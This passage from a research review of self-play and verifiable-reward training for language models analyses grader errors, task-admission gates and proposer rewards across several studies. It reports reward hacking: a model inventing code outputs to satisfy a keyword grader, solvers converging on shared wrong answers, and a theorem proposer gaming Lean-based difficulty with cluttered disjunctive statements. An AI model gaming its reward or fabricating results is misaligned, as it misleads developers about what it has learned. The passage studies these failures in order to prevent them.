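In another test, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and then invent the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader. Inserting "python" into a normal solution would have earned the same reward without hurting accuracy, but the model already associated the word with a whole way of answering, and training reinforced all of it.

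A lower error rate can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting nearby wrong answers on both sides of the true value made training plateau, while accepting them on only one side could make it collapse, despite a strictly lower error rate.

Systematic errors don't always lead to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The share of wrong programs that passed the tests didn't grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently found no general trick for passing them.

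### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that detecting this kind of exploitation from the training data alone is impossible in general. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is the usual name for training on automatically checked answers.

Two training runs could use the same tasks, starting model and grader, with every accepted answer correct in one run and some wrong in the other. Because training depends only on the grader's verdicts, both runs would produce the same answers, rewards and updates, and no program could use these records to tell the runs apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers.

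The proof shows why more detailed logs of rewards and probabilities can't replace checking some answers. It doesn't rule out every kind of monitoring, because a person who notices bad arithmetic in an accepted answer is using knowledge from outside the record.

Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for accepted errors to become a larger share of accepted answers. They assume a grader that accepts every correct answer. In the constructed example, this would keep the ratio between correct answers and the special error constant, but in a neural network the ratio can change because all answers depend on the same weights. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the weights most increases the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively. If $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, that share grows when

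$$(s_H - s_G)^{\top}(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors, and do so even more. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same. Exploitation can therefore reinforce itself once it is common enough. In a small simulation, correctness improved when errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

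The researchers then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness. The training update then makes the errors found less likely, leaving out any part of this correction that would change how quickly overall acceptance rises. If accepted errors become rarer while acceptance keeps rising, correct answers must be taking their place. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter raised it to 95.2%.

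This is encouraging, but the task made errors unusually easy to correct. The prompt offered the same shortcut every time, and before reinforcement learning began, the model had already practised both correct answers and wrong answers that the grader accepted. Egashira and colleagues needed much more outside checking. According to Gupta and Joshi, using a perfect grader on every tenth step meant that their runs improved late instead of levelling off, but preventing collapse required one on every second step.

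### Bad tasks in the self-play loop

So far, the tasks have been fixed and valid. In self-play, the proposer can also fill the training pool with tasks that nobody could learn from. Pu and colleagues separated the effects of bad tasks from those of wrong verdicts by turning the admission gate on and off under different rewards.

Besides predicting the output of Python functions, their models evaluated expressions in a small language with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, `ADD(x, MUL(y, 2))` gives 7 when x is 1 and y is 3. Every expression that runs gives exactly one integer, and the models hadn't seen the language before.

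The solver trained on either the interpreter's verdicts or agreement. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's accuracy, measured against the interpreter's output in the grounded version and against the output the proposer labeled as correct in the ungrounded version. An ungrounded proposer could therefore earn a high reward for an easy program by labeling the wrong output as correct.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
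|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| grounded | grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| grounded | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| ungrounded | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| grounded | grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| ungrounded | grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| grounded | agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| ungrounded | agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. All three runs with the gate learned, and all four without it collapsed. The models with the gate also got better at finding a program's input and writing code, while those without it got worse.

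The agreement-trained solvers did almost as well as the grounded one when the gate was on. This is surprising for a model that starts at 14%, since a model can't learn an answer from votes if it rarely gives that answer. The model could probably already find many of the answers but didn't reliably give them in the required form.

Without the gate, training on Python collapsed in two ways. In one, solvers trained on agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues measured this by subtracting true accuracy from the agreement reward. The difference reached nearly 1.0 within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers were nearly unanimous and nearly all wrong.

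Grounded solvers failed because the pool filled with programs whose output changes between runs. For example, Python can list the words in a set in a different order on each run, so the solver can match the recorded order only by luck. The proposer gets a high reward for such programs because the solver nearly always fails.

This explains why learning stopped, but not why accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. According to the reasoning about $J$, an uninformative reward should leave accuracy drifting around its starting value. The bad tasks must have rewarded a particular wrong way of answering, which the researchers don't identify.

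Experiments in the small language separate the effect of bad tasks from that of wrong verdicts. With the gate off, solvers trained on agreement got worse, while those trained on grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy. An expression that divides by zero can still enter the pool, but it has no correct output to match. If the grounded reward is zero for every answer, the task produces no update, whereas an agreement reward still reinforces the most common answer.

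### A grounded proposer can make things worse

With the gate off and the solver training on agreement, Python runs collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to converge on a shared mistake.

A simpler explanation may be that a grounded proposer earns more when the solver's answers are really wrong, so it learns to propose programs that the solver gets wrong. An agreement reward is most likely to reinforce a mistake on those tasks. In the rounding example, the proposer would earn 5/8 for the question about `round(2.5) + round(3.5)`, and the solver's reward would then favour the wrong answer. An ungrounded proposer can earn its reward by making false claims about easy programs, so its training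 does less to steer it towards the solver's real weaknesses. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The paradox concerns the speed of the collapse and rests on a comparison between two Python runs that both ended near zero. On the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the run with the ungrounded proposer at 0.18, so grounding the proposer may have helped there. With the gate on, grounding the proposer did no visible harm on either task.

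### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues also tried partly strict gates, which admit every valid program and admit each invalid one with probability $\varepsilon$, the leak rate. In these Python runs, neither the proposer nor the solver had a grounded reward.

A leak rate of 0.05 changed the training signals, raising the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the output-prediction test hardly changed, going from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, but fell to 0.004 at 0.40.

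The model lost nearly all of the skill it was practising, but an average that included other kinds of test did not show the loss. At a leak rate of 0.40, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below that value only at a leak rate of 0.70.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how many invalid tasks the proposer writes. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals are invalid and the leak rate is 0.05. The gate admits 60 good tasks and about 2 bad ones, so 3% of the new tasks are bad. If 90 of 100 proposals are later invalid, the same gate admits 10 good tasks and about 4.5 bad ones, so 31% are bad. The share of bad tasks can therefore become large even at a low leak rate if bad tasks earn the proposer high rewards.

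The researchers calculate $J$ for the gate as $1 - \varepsilon$, which is positive for every leak rate below 1. They compare their result with that of Rad and colleagues and conclude that self-play needs a much higher $J$ than fixed tasks do. The feedback from the proposer makes this plausible, but the comparison mixes two kinds of error, because Rad and colleagues' $J$ describes verdicts on answers and the gate's $J$ describes decisions about tasks. The solver's agreement reward also had errors, and its $J$ could have been negative on many tasks even when the gate's was positive.

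In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 0.05. Accuracy matched that of the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. The researchers take this as evidence that loosening the gate is harmful even after training has stabilized. But the same leak rate from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the later drop could be due to variation between runs.

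Even with a strict gate, the model eventually stops learning. In the fully grounded run, progress was fast for the first 160 steps, slower until about step 440 as the model reused old tasks, and then stopped. Late in the strict run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. The main obstacle was finding programs of suitable difficulty, so loosening the gate wouldn't have helped.

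### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate keeps self-play stable under every reward they tested, and that no reward does so without the gate. The Python results fit this conclusion, but it is too broad.

The strict gate is grounded because it runs every program twice. An agreement-trained solver behind this gate still relies on Python to remove tasks without a stable answer, even though Python's output never affects the solver's reward. The experiment moved the grounding from the verdict to the choice of tasks. The finding is still useful because it suggests that checking whether a question has an answer can sometimes give much of the benefit of checking the answers themselves.

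On the small language, grounded rewards prevented collapse without the gate. It is less clear whether the gate helped the solver learn. The ungrounded proposer and grounded solver scored 0.58 without the gate, while the three runs with the gate scored 0.60 to 0.63. The test had only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

A strict gate may not be enough in longer runs either. He and colleagues used human-written mathematics problems, which are about as strict a gate as possible, yet nearly all their runs with agreement or confidence rewards deteriorated, some only after about 1,000 steps. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, so their stable runs might also have failed with more training.

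All these self-play runs started from one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and the researchers report no repeated runs or error bars. A fall from 0.67 to 0.007 is too large to dismiss as chance, especially since all four Python runs without the gate collapsed. The four-point difference between grounded and agreement rewards is much less certain.

The most useful missing experiment would test a strict gate that doesn't run code. *R-Zero*, for instance, admits a question when enough of the solver's answers agree, so a question with a popular wrong answer can easily pass. Pu and colleagues' results don't show whether such a gate would keep training stable, and most subjects outside programming and formal mathematics have no interpreter to provide a better gate.

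## Rewarding the proposer for useful tasks

An admission gate can keep broken tasks out of the training pool, but a valid, correctly graded task can still be useless for training. Self-play in chess and Go avoids this problem because every game is practice at the game being learned. Answer checkers don't measure whether a generated task is useful, so designers usually reward the proposer for difficulty instead.

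### Rewards based on the pass rate

Let $p$ be the solver's pass rate, the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. *Absolute Zero* gives the proposer a reward of $1-p$, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. *R-Zero* uses $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, but its $p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. SPICE, the system that makes tasks from documents, uses

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(p(1-p) - 0.25\right)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

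Here $p(1-p)$ is again the variance of the solver's results, so the reward peaks at a pass rate of 50%. SPICE (Liu et al.) compares these three rewards with a threshold that gives 1 to any task the solver solves on some attempts but not all. The last column of the table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 11 benchmarks after training, up from 35.8 before training.

| Reward | $p$ = 1/8 | $p$ = 4/8 | $p$ = 7/8 | Score after training |
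|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 40.7 |
| threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41.4 |
| *R-Zero* | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 43.6 |
| SPICE | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 44.9 |

When the system estimates the solver's success rate from only eight attempts, the reward from *Absolute Zero* is highest on average for tasks with a true success rate of about 26%, rather than for almost impossible ones. For a true success rate of $p$, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$. The second term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the task earns nothing. This happens often with very hard tasks.

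The figures for *R-Zero* apply when the most common answer is correct. If only one of eight answers is correct, the reward can range from 0.25 to 1, depending on how many of the wrong answers agree.

SPICE's reward is flatter than R-Zero's near a 50% pass rate. At a pass rate of 3/8, SPICE gives 0.99 and R-Zero gives 0.75. This makes SPICE's reward less sensitive to luck, since a task with a true success rate of 50% is solved in exactly four of eight attempts only 27% of the time.

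Rewards that peak at 50% scored higher, but the 40.7 for the *Absolute Zero* reward is doubtful. It matches Liu and colleagues' run of the complete Absolute Zero system on all 11 benchmarks. That system practises on its own Python tasks, so the tasks may explain the low score, rather than the reward. The other three rows are easier to compare. SPICE's reward beat *R-Zero*'s on every benchmark, though only by 1.3 points on average, and beat the threshold by 3.5.

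The best difficulty may also depend on the system, since a reward that peaked at 50% did slightly worse in Chae and colleagues' test of Absolute Zero.

SPICE's proposer learned to write harder questions. When Liu and colleagues tested the solver from step 200 on questions from later versions of the proposer, the solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. Training the proposer also worked better than using a stronger, fixed one. The solver scored 44.9 when the small model learned to write its own questions, compared with 43.0 when a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote them.

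But a falling pass rate doesn't show why the questions are harder. All of these rewards give two tasks with the same pass rate (or, for *R-Zero*, the same agreement) the same score, even if one requires a new idea and the other just a very long multiplication.

### Adding a Guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty eventually fills the training pool with artificially complicated tasks. They think most earlier experiments were too short to show this. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide, a language model that scores the tasks instead of the answers.

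The solver, the proposer (called the Conjecturer) and the Guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs. The solver and the proposer then train separately, while the Guide stays fixed.

The goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target statements. The researchers took these from a large set of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate level. They removed easy problems and tried to remove false ones. Each round has four steps:

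1. For each target that the solver hasn't proved yet, the proposer reads the target and writes a related but simpler statement.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out statements that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by the Guide's score.

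The difficulty score, which resembles the reward in *Absolute Zero*, is one minus the solver's success rate, except that it is zero when the solver never succeeds or when the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

The Guide rates a statement's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives a redundancy rating of 1 if the statement has unnecessary premises and 0 if it doesn't. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Otherwise,

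$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\left(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\right)$$

Suppose the solver proves a new statement in two of eight attempts. If the Guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 0 and a redundancy of 0, its score is 7 and the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the conclusion instead has a complexity of 3, the reward is zero, even if practicing on the statement would help the solver.

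### More theorems than reinforcement learning alone

The main measure is the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of this share over the number of attempts, and used it to estimate where each method would level off. They estimated that Self-Guided Self-Play would level off at 67.1%, which they report as 7% higher than the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that trained on the targets alone. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that method's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds. It also overtook STP, Dong and Ma's earlier theorem-proving system, after about a million attempts.

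After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could prove with four attempts at each. This is impressive for its size, but the comparison is far from equal because the smaller model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on the results.

The reinforcement-learning baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts. Some of this advantage comes from the extra attempts, and some comes from the researchers selecting the problems that one baseline run had failed to prove. A second run of the same baseline would probably prove a few of them by luck.

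As the solver got closer to its first proof of a target, more of the related statements that the proposer had written for that target became suitable for training. This is consistent with the statements serving as stepping stones, but it would also happen if the solver were simply getting better at everything.

### How the proposer gamed a perfect checker

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Bailey and colleagues ran it without some of them.

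| Proposer sees an unsolved target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | estimated limit of 67.1% |
| yes | yes | no | estimated limit of 65.5% |
| yes | no | no | better than the baseline, worse than the two runs above |
| no | yes | no | no better than the baseline |

About 4 million attempts into the run without the Guide, the proposer began to write many more statements that the solver could prove some of the time. This gave the solver more to train on, but the extra practice didn't help with the targets.

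By then, over 80% of the proposer's statements had disjunctive conclusions, which claim that at least one of several things is true. Fewer than 10% of the targets had this form. The proposer's conclusions had also grown to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions, on average.

Such statements are poor practice because adding alternatives can lower the solver's pass rate without requiring any more mathematics. One example is the claim that, for every whole number $n$, either $n^2 + n$ is even, or $n$ is prime, or $n = 7$. The first part is always true, so a proof can ignore the other two, but the solver still has to work out which part to prove and will sometimes choose badly.

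Lean was working correctly, but the proposer could still raise its reward by writing cluttered statements, because the pass rate is based on Lean's verdicts and doesn't distinguish clutter from mathematical difficulty. This is reward hacking, and a better answer checker wouldn't prevent it.

A simple way to keep the proposer from learning bad habits is to leave it untrained, and AlphaProof also uses a fixed problem generator. But in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the untrained proposer kept writing the same range of statements. The solver soon mastered them, so fewer useful tasks remained and it had little to train on except the original targets.

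The proposer that never saw a target wrote many difficult statements, but they didn't help the solver prove more targets than the baseline did. This run also had no Guide, so the fairest comparison is with the run that lacked only the Guide. The only difference between those two runs was whether the proposer saw which targets remained unsolved, and this had a larger effect than the Guide did.

The solver's training method also matters. When the researchers used CISPO, which compares answers within a group as GRPO does, the solver's attempts at a statement became almost identical. It then tended to prove a statement in all eight attempts or in none. Neither outcome gives the proposer any reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The system's estimated limit was about the same as CISPO's without a proposer.

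### Judging tasks instead of answers

The Guide is a frozen, ungrounded judge, like the one that Zhou's solver learned to exploit with wrong answers. When that judge overrated a wrong answer, training made the answer more likely. The Guide probably does less damage because its mistakes don't affect the grading of proofs. If it overrates a pointless statement, the solver wastes some attempts on it, but Lean still rejects every wrong proof.

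The proposer could learn to write statements that only look relevant. The main run showed little sign of this, as the average score the Guide gave started high and stayed high while the difficulty score rose. A proposer that already scores well with the Guide has less to gain from finding the Guide's weaknesses.

The researchers also improved the Guide by hand. During a long trial run, they read the proposer's statements, looked for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize them. In the final version, they instructed the Guide to give conclusions with several unrelated alternatives a complexity of at least 3, which makes the reward zero. It is therefore unsurprising that Self-Guided Self-Play produced few such conclusions. This result shows that a model can apply a rule against a flaw people have already noticed, which is a weaker claim than the researchers' hypothesis that models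 can judge whether a task is useful for reaching a goal.

The researchers also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. They did this to fix its formatting, because the original model produced a readable score only about half the time, but the examples may also have improved its judgement.

The measured benefit of the Guide is small, at 1.6 points between estimated limits of 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for the main run to random halves of its data, the estimate varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. These figures don't include variation between separate training runs. Still, the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, so a small real benefit is plausible. The advantage over reinforcement learning alone is much larger than the uncertainty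 in the fit.

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of tasks that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to give high scores to tasks that the solver practised on shortly before proving the corresponding target. The Guide would then learn from an observed result. But the solver practises on many statements in the same round, so it's hard to know which ones led to the proof.

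### Learnable information as a general condition

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose a more general test of whether generated tasks are worth training on. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, they argue that self-play keeps improving a model only if the "learnable information" in its tasks increases from round to round.

Learnable information is the structure in some data that a model with limited size and computing time can discover. A page of zeros contains almost none because there is hardly anything to discover. A page of random digits also contains almost none because no model can predict them. To define the quantity, let $X$ be the data and choose the model $P$, from those within the limits, that minimizes

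$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the description of the model, and the second is how much of the data the model cannot predict. Learnable information, or epiplexity, is the value of the first term for the best model.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so the researchers estimate it by training a model on the tasks and adding up how much its predictions improve. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8 when it first sees it and 1/2 after training, that token contributes $\log_2 8 - \log_2 2 = 2$ bits.

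They tested the idea by running nine rounds of Absolute Zero with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the results for induction, the task of writing a program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's reward | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Learnable information (thousand bits) | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |

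Liu and colleagues conclude that rising rewards can hide unstable task quality. This is plausible, but the jumps in their estimate may come from how they measured it. The estimate keeps switching between two levels, one about six times the other, and the estimates for the other two kinds of task also cluster around two levels. The method trains the measuring model for several passes over the data and takes the estimate from whichever pass gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the tasks could change which pass is used.

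The experiment also compares the measure with rewards, not with accuracy on outside problems, so it can't show whether the solver learned more in rounds with more learnable information.

The proposed condition for progress seems both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because ten thousand exercises in the grammar of an invented language would contain plenty of learnable structure without helping anyone prove theorems. The researchers acknowledge that some learnable information may be useless for the task. It is too strong because the amount of learnable information shouldn't have to increase. The solver can keep improving if each round contains the same amount of material it hasn't yet learned. Even so, other researchers have begun to rely on the condition. *SCOPE* (2026), a self-play system for open-ended tasks, uses it to justify hiding the source document from the solver, but this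 doesn't test the condition.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a related measure. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then check how much worse it predicts those from the next. If it predicts both rounds equally well, the second probably adds little new material.

The researchers ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each. In all six, the measure fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping training once the measure had stayed that low for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the result from picking the best checkpoint afterwards. The measure is therefore a useful warning signal, especially since it requires no correct answers.

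The measure can also influence which tasks the proposer learns to write. Wang and colleagues started with *R-Zero*'s reward, which includes a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. They gave more weight to updates from questions that were harder for the small model to predict than the previous round's average, and did the same for the solver's answers. With the stopping rule already in place, this raised the average mathematics score from 52.5 to 53.6, a smaller gain than the 2.3 points the stopping rule had added on its own.

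A small improvement is unsurprising, because novel problems aren't always useful. A problem can be hard to predict because it is nonsense, or because it is a new kind of problem that the solver can already do. When the researchers selected outside problems for further training, choosing novel ones worked less well than choosing those that resembled the solver's mistakes. Combining the two criteria worked best once they had added at least 1,500 problems.

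This fits the results of Self-Guided Self-Play, where showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more than the Guide's evaluation of the proposer's statements. In both experiments, the most useful information was what the solver still couldn't do. Bailey and colleagues got that information from 3,323 problems they had chosen in advance and from Lean's record of which remained unproved.

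## Information from outside the model: documents, human examples and environments

Lean could check proofs of Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 problems, but it couldn't have supplied the problems. A checker is even less help with facts about the world. Suppose a proposer writes a Python program that looks up Australia's capital in a table that wrongly lists Sydney. "Sydney" is the correct output of that program, so a solver that predicts it earns the full reward, and nothing in this loop would correct the table.

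The rules of Go determine the value of every position, so a program with unlimited computing time could work out perfect play from them alone. No such rules exist for medicine or history. Someone had to observe that grapefruit juice interferes with certain drugs, and nobody can derive the date of a treaty from first principles. A model that hasn't already learned such a fact has to get it from documents, people or an environment in which it can act.

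### Questions drawn from documents

SPICE, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2025, takes its facts from text. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens and writes a question, with a reference answer taken from the passage. The solver sees only the question. A program then uses fixed rules to compare the solver's answer with the reference answer. So that this works in any subject, the proposer writes either multiple-choice questions or questions whose answer is a number, an expression or a short piece of text.

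The proposer's questions changed during training. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, it generated a question at step 50 about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. At step 480, its question described a fictional planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and the solver had to calculate how far away the star is. The second question is better practice in reasoning but teaches little astronomy, because it supplies almost every figure the solver needs.

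SPICE may teach fewer facts than its use of documents suggests. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the solver samples, and a solver rarely guesses a fact it has never seen. Multiple-choice questions help because the solver can pick the correct answer from four options. However, SPICE draws 128 documents in each of 640 rounds, so each of its 20,000 documents comes up only about four times, which is probably too few for the solver to memorize much.

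The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The OctoThinker models derive from Llama.

| Starting model | Before training | *R-Zero* | *Absolute Zero* | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

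SPICE did best on all four models. R-Zero and Absolute Zero scored much closer to each other. On OctoThinker-8B, R-Zero, which uses a majority vote, scored slightly higher than Absolute Zero, which uses a Python interpreter. R-Zero's own comparison had found the same order in mathematics.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without documents to isolate the documents' effect. The model started at 35.8 and reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without, so about 60% of the gain didn't require them. The main results give 44.9 for the same model and method, so a one-point difference shouldn't count for much.

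The choice of documents had a clearer effect.

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| general subjects only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The model improved mainly in the subjects its documents covered. This is better evidence than the three-point difference in the overall score that the documents matter.

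The main weakness is that the reference answer, which Liu and colleagues call the "gold" answer, may be wrong, either because the passage is wrong or because the model misreads it. Suppose a passage gives one dose of a drug for adults and another for children. If the proposer writes a question about the adult dose but records the children's dose as the reference answer, a solver that gives the right dose gets no reward.

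SPICE's reward for the proposer offers some protection against wrong reference answers, because it peaks when half of the solver's answers match the reference. If the solver never gives the wrong reference answer, the proposer earns almost nothing, but it can still earn the full reward if the solver makes the same mistake about half the time.

### Starting from the answer

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, reverse the order and choose the answer before the question. They train agents that answer questions by using a search engine, and a single model again plays both roles:

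1. The system draws an answer from a prepared list, such as a person's name.
2. The proposer searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for facts about it and writes a question that leads to this answer.
3. The solver tries to answer from the documents the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones, without searching. If it fails, the system discards the question.
4. The solver attempts the remaining questions by searching for itself. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate.

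Without the third step, the proposer could earn the maximum reward by writing a question that doesn't lead to the chosen answer. The unrelated documents help catch questions that work only within the documents the proposer found. For example, if the proposer has found biographies of five people, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" has a clear answer among those five but makes no sense as a search question. An unrelated document may mention someone born earlier, which makes the solver more likely to fail the check.

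The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 41.5 |
| self-play without the check | 42.2 |
| with the check, no unrelated documents | 46.9 |
| with the check, one unrelated document | 46.2 |
| with the check, four unrelated documents | 49.5 |
| with the check, seven unrelated documents | 45.3 |

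Without the check, self-play achieved almost nothing, even though the proposer had the same answers and encyclopedia. So outside information was not enough without a way to remove bad questions. This fits Pu and colleagues' experiments, where the admission gate was also important. The scores don't change smoothly with the number of unrelated documents, so some of the advantage of using four may be luck.

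The check is only partly grounded. The documents are real, but the solver model has to read them, and another model judges whether the solver's answer means the same as the intended one. Passing the check shows that the evidence led the solver to the intended answer, but other answers may also fit.

The agent can search the same encyclopedia during the tests, so it mainly needs to learn how to find the facts rather than store them in its weights. This may be why a model with no instruction tuning gained the most, rising from 22.3 to 48.7, while three models already trained as search agents gained only about two points each.

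Lu and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised, but their list of answers comes from existing public training sets. *SearchMaster* (2026), which introduces another self-play system for search agents, objects that a fixed list prevents open-ended exploration. It also argues that the solver's success rate is a coarse signal because it doesn't show whether a question required more than a shallow lookup.

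### A few thousand human questions

R-Zero's scores declined after a few rounds of training on its own questions. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to stabilize this kind of training with a small number of human examples. Their system, R-Few, uses about 2,300 or 11,600 questions (1% or 5%) from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web.

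The proposer receives between zero and five of the human questions, chosen at random, before writing a new question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions, limited to those it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. A majority vote still determines the answers to the generated questions, but the human ones come with answers and carry extra weight.

The table shows averages over nine benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3 base model. Another group trained the General-Reasoner model on all of WebInstruct.

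| Method | Human questions | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| *R-Zero* | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 0, but 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 8 billion parameters, R-Few beat General-Reasoner, which was trained on 20 times as many human questions. The lead came entirely from the AMC competition problems. Over the other eight benchmarks, R-Few averaged 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. Matching General-Reasoner with a twentieth of the questions is a good result, although the smaller R-Few model remained 3.6 points behind.

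The benefit of the first 2,300 questions is less certain. With the smaller model, R-Zero averaged 48.2 in Yu, Liang and colleagues' run and 46.6 in Liu and colleagues' run on the same nine benchmarks. This 1.6-point difference is about as large as the improvement from R-Zero to R-Few with 2,300 questions. Absolute Zero averages 46.9, so R-Zero scores higher than it in the first run but slightly lower in the second.

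The ablations don't include training on the 11,600 human questions alone, so it isn't clear how much the generated questions added.

The human examples had a more obvious effect on the questions. Without them, R-Zero's score for variety, based on how many different pairs of adjacent words appear, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It rose later only as the questions became much longer, and longer text contains more different pairs. The longer questions were also harder to answer, so, like the cluttered theorems that Bailey and colleagues' proposer wrote, they could look like useful practice without requiring deeper reasoning. R-Few's questions became harder while their length and variety stayed steady.

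Examples can also widen the range of tasks that a proposer writes. Yu, Mou and colleagues had language models write 1,000 requests under each of several conditions. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different kinds of request but not whether the requests make sense. Without examples, the highest score was 12.0, from DeepSeek-V4. Prompts that drew on a whole set of 175 human-written instructions gave a score of 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the human set itself.

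### Tasks in a software environment

An agent can also learn facts by acting. For example, it can open a banking app to find out whether an account has enough money for a payment.

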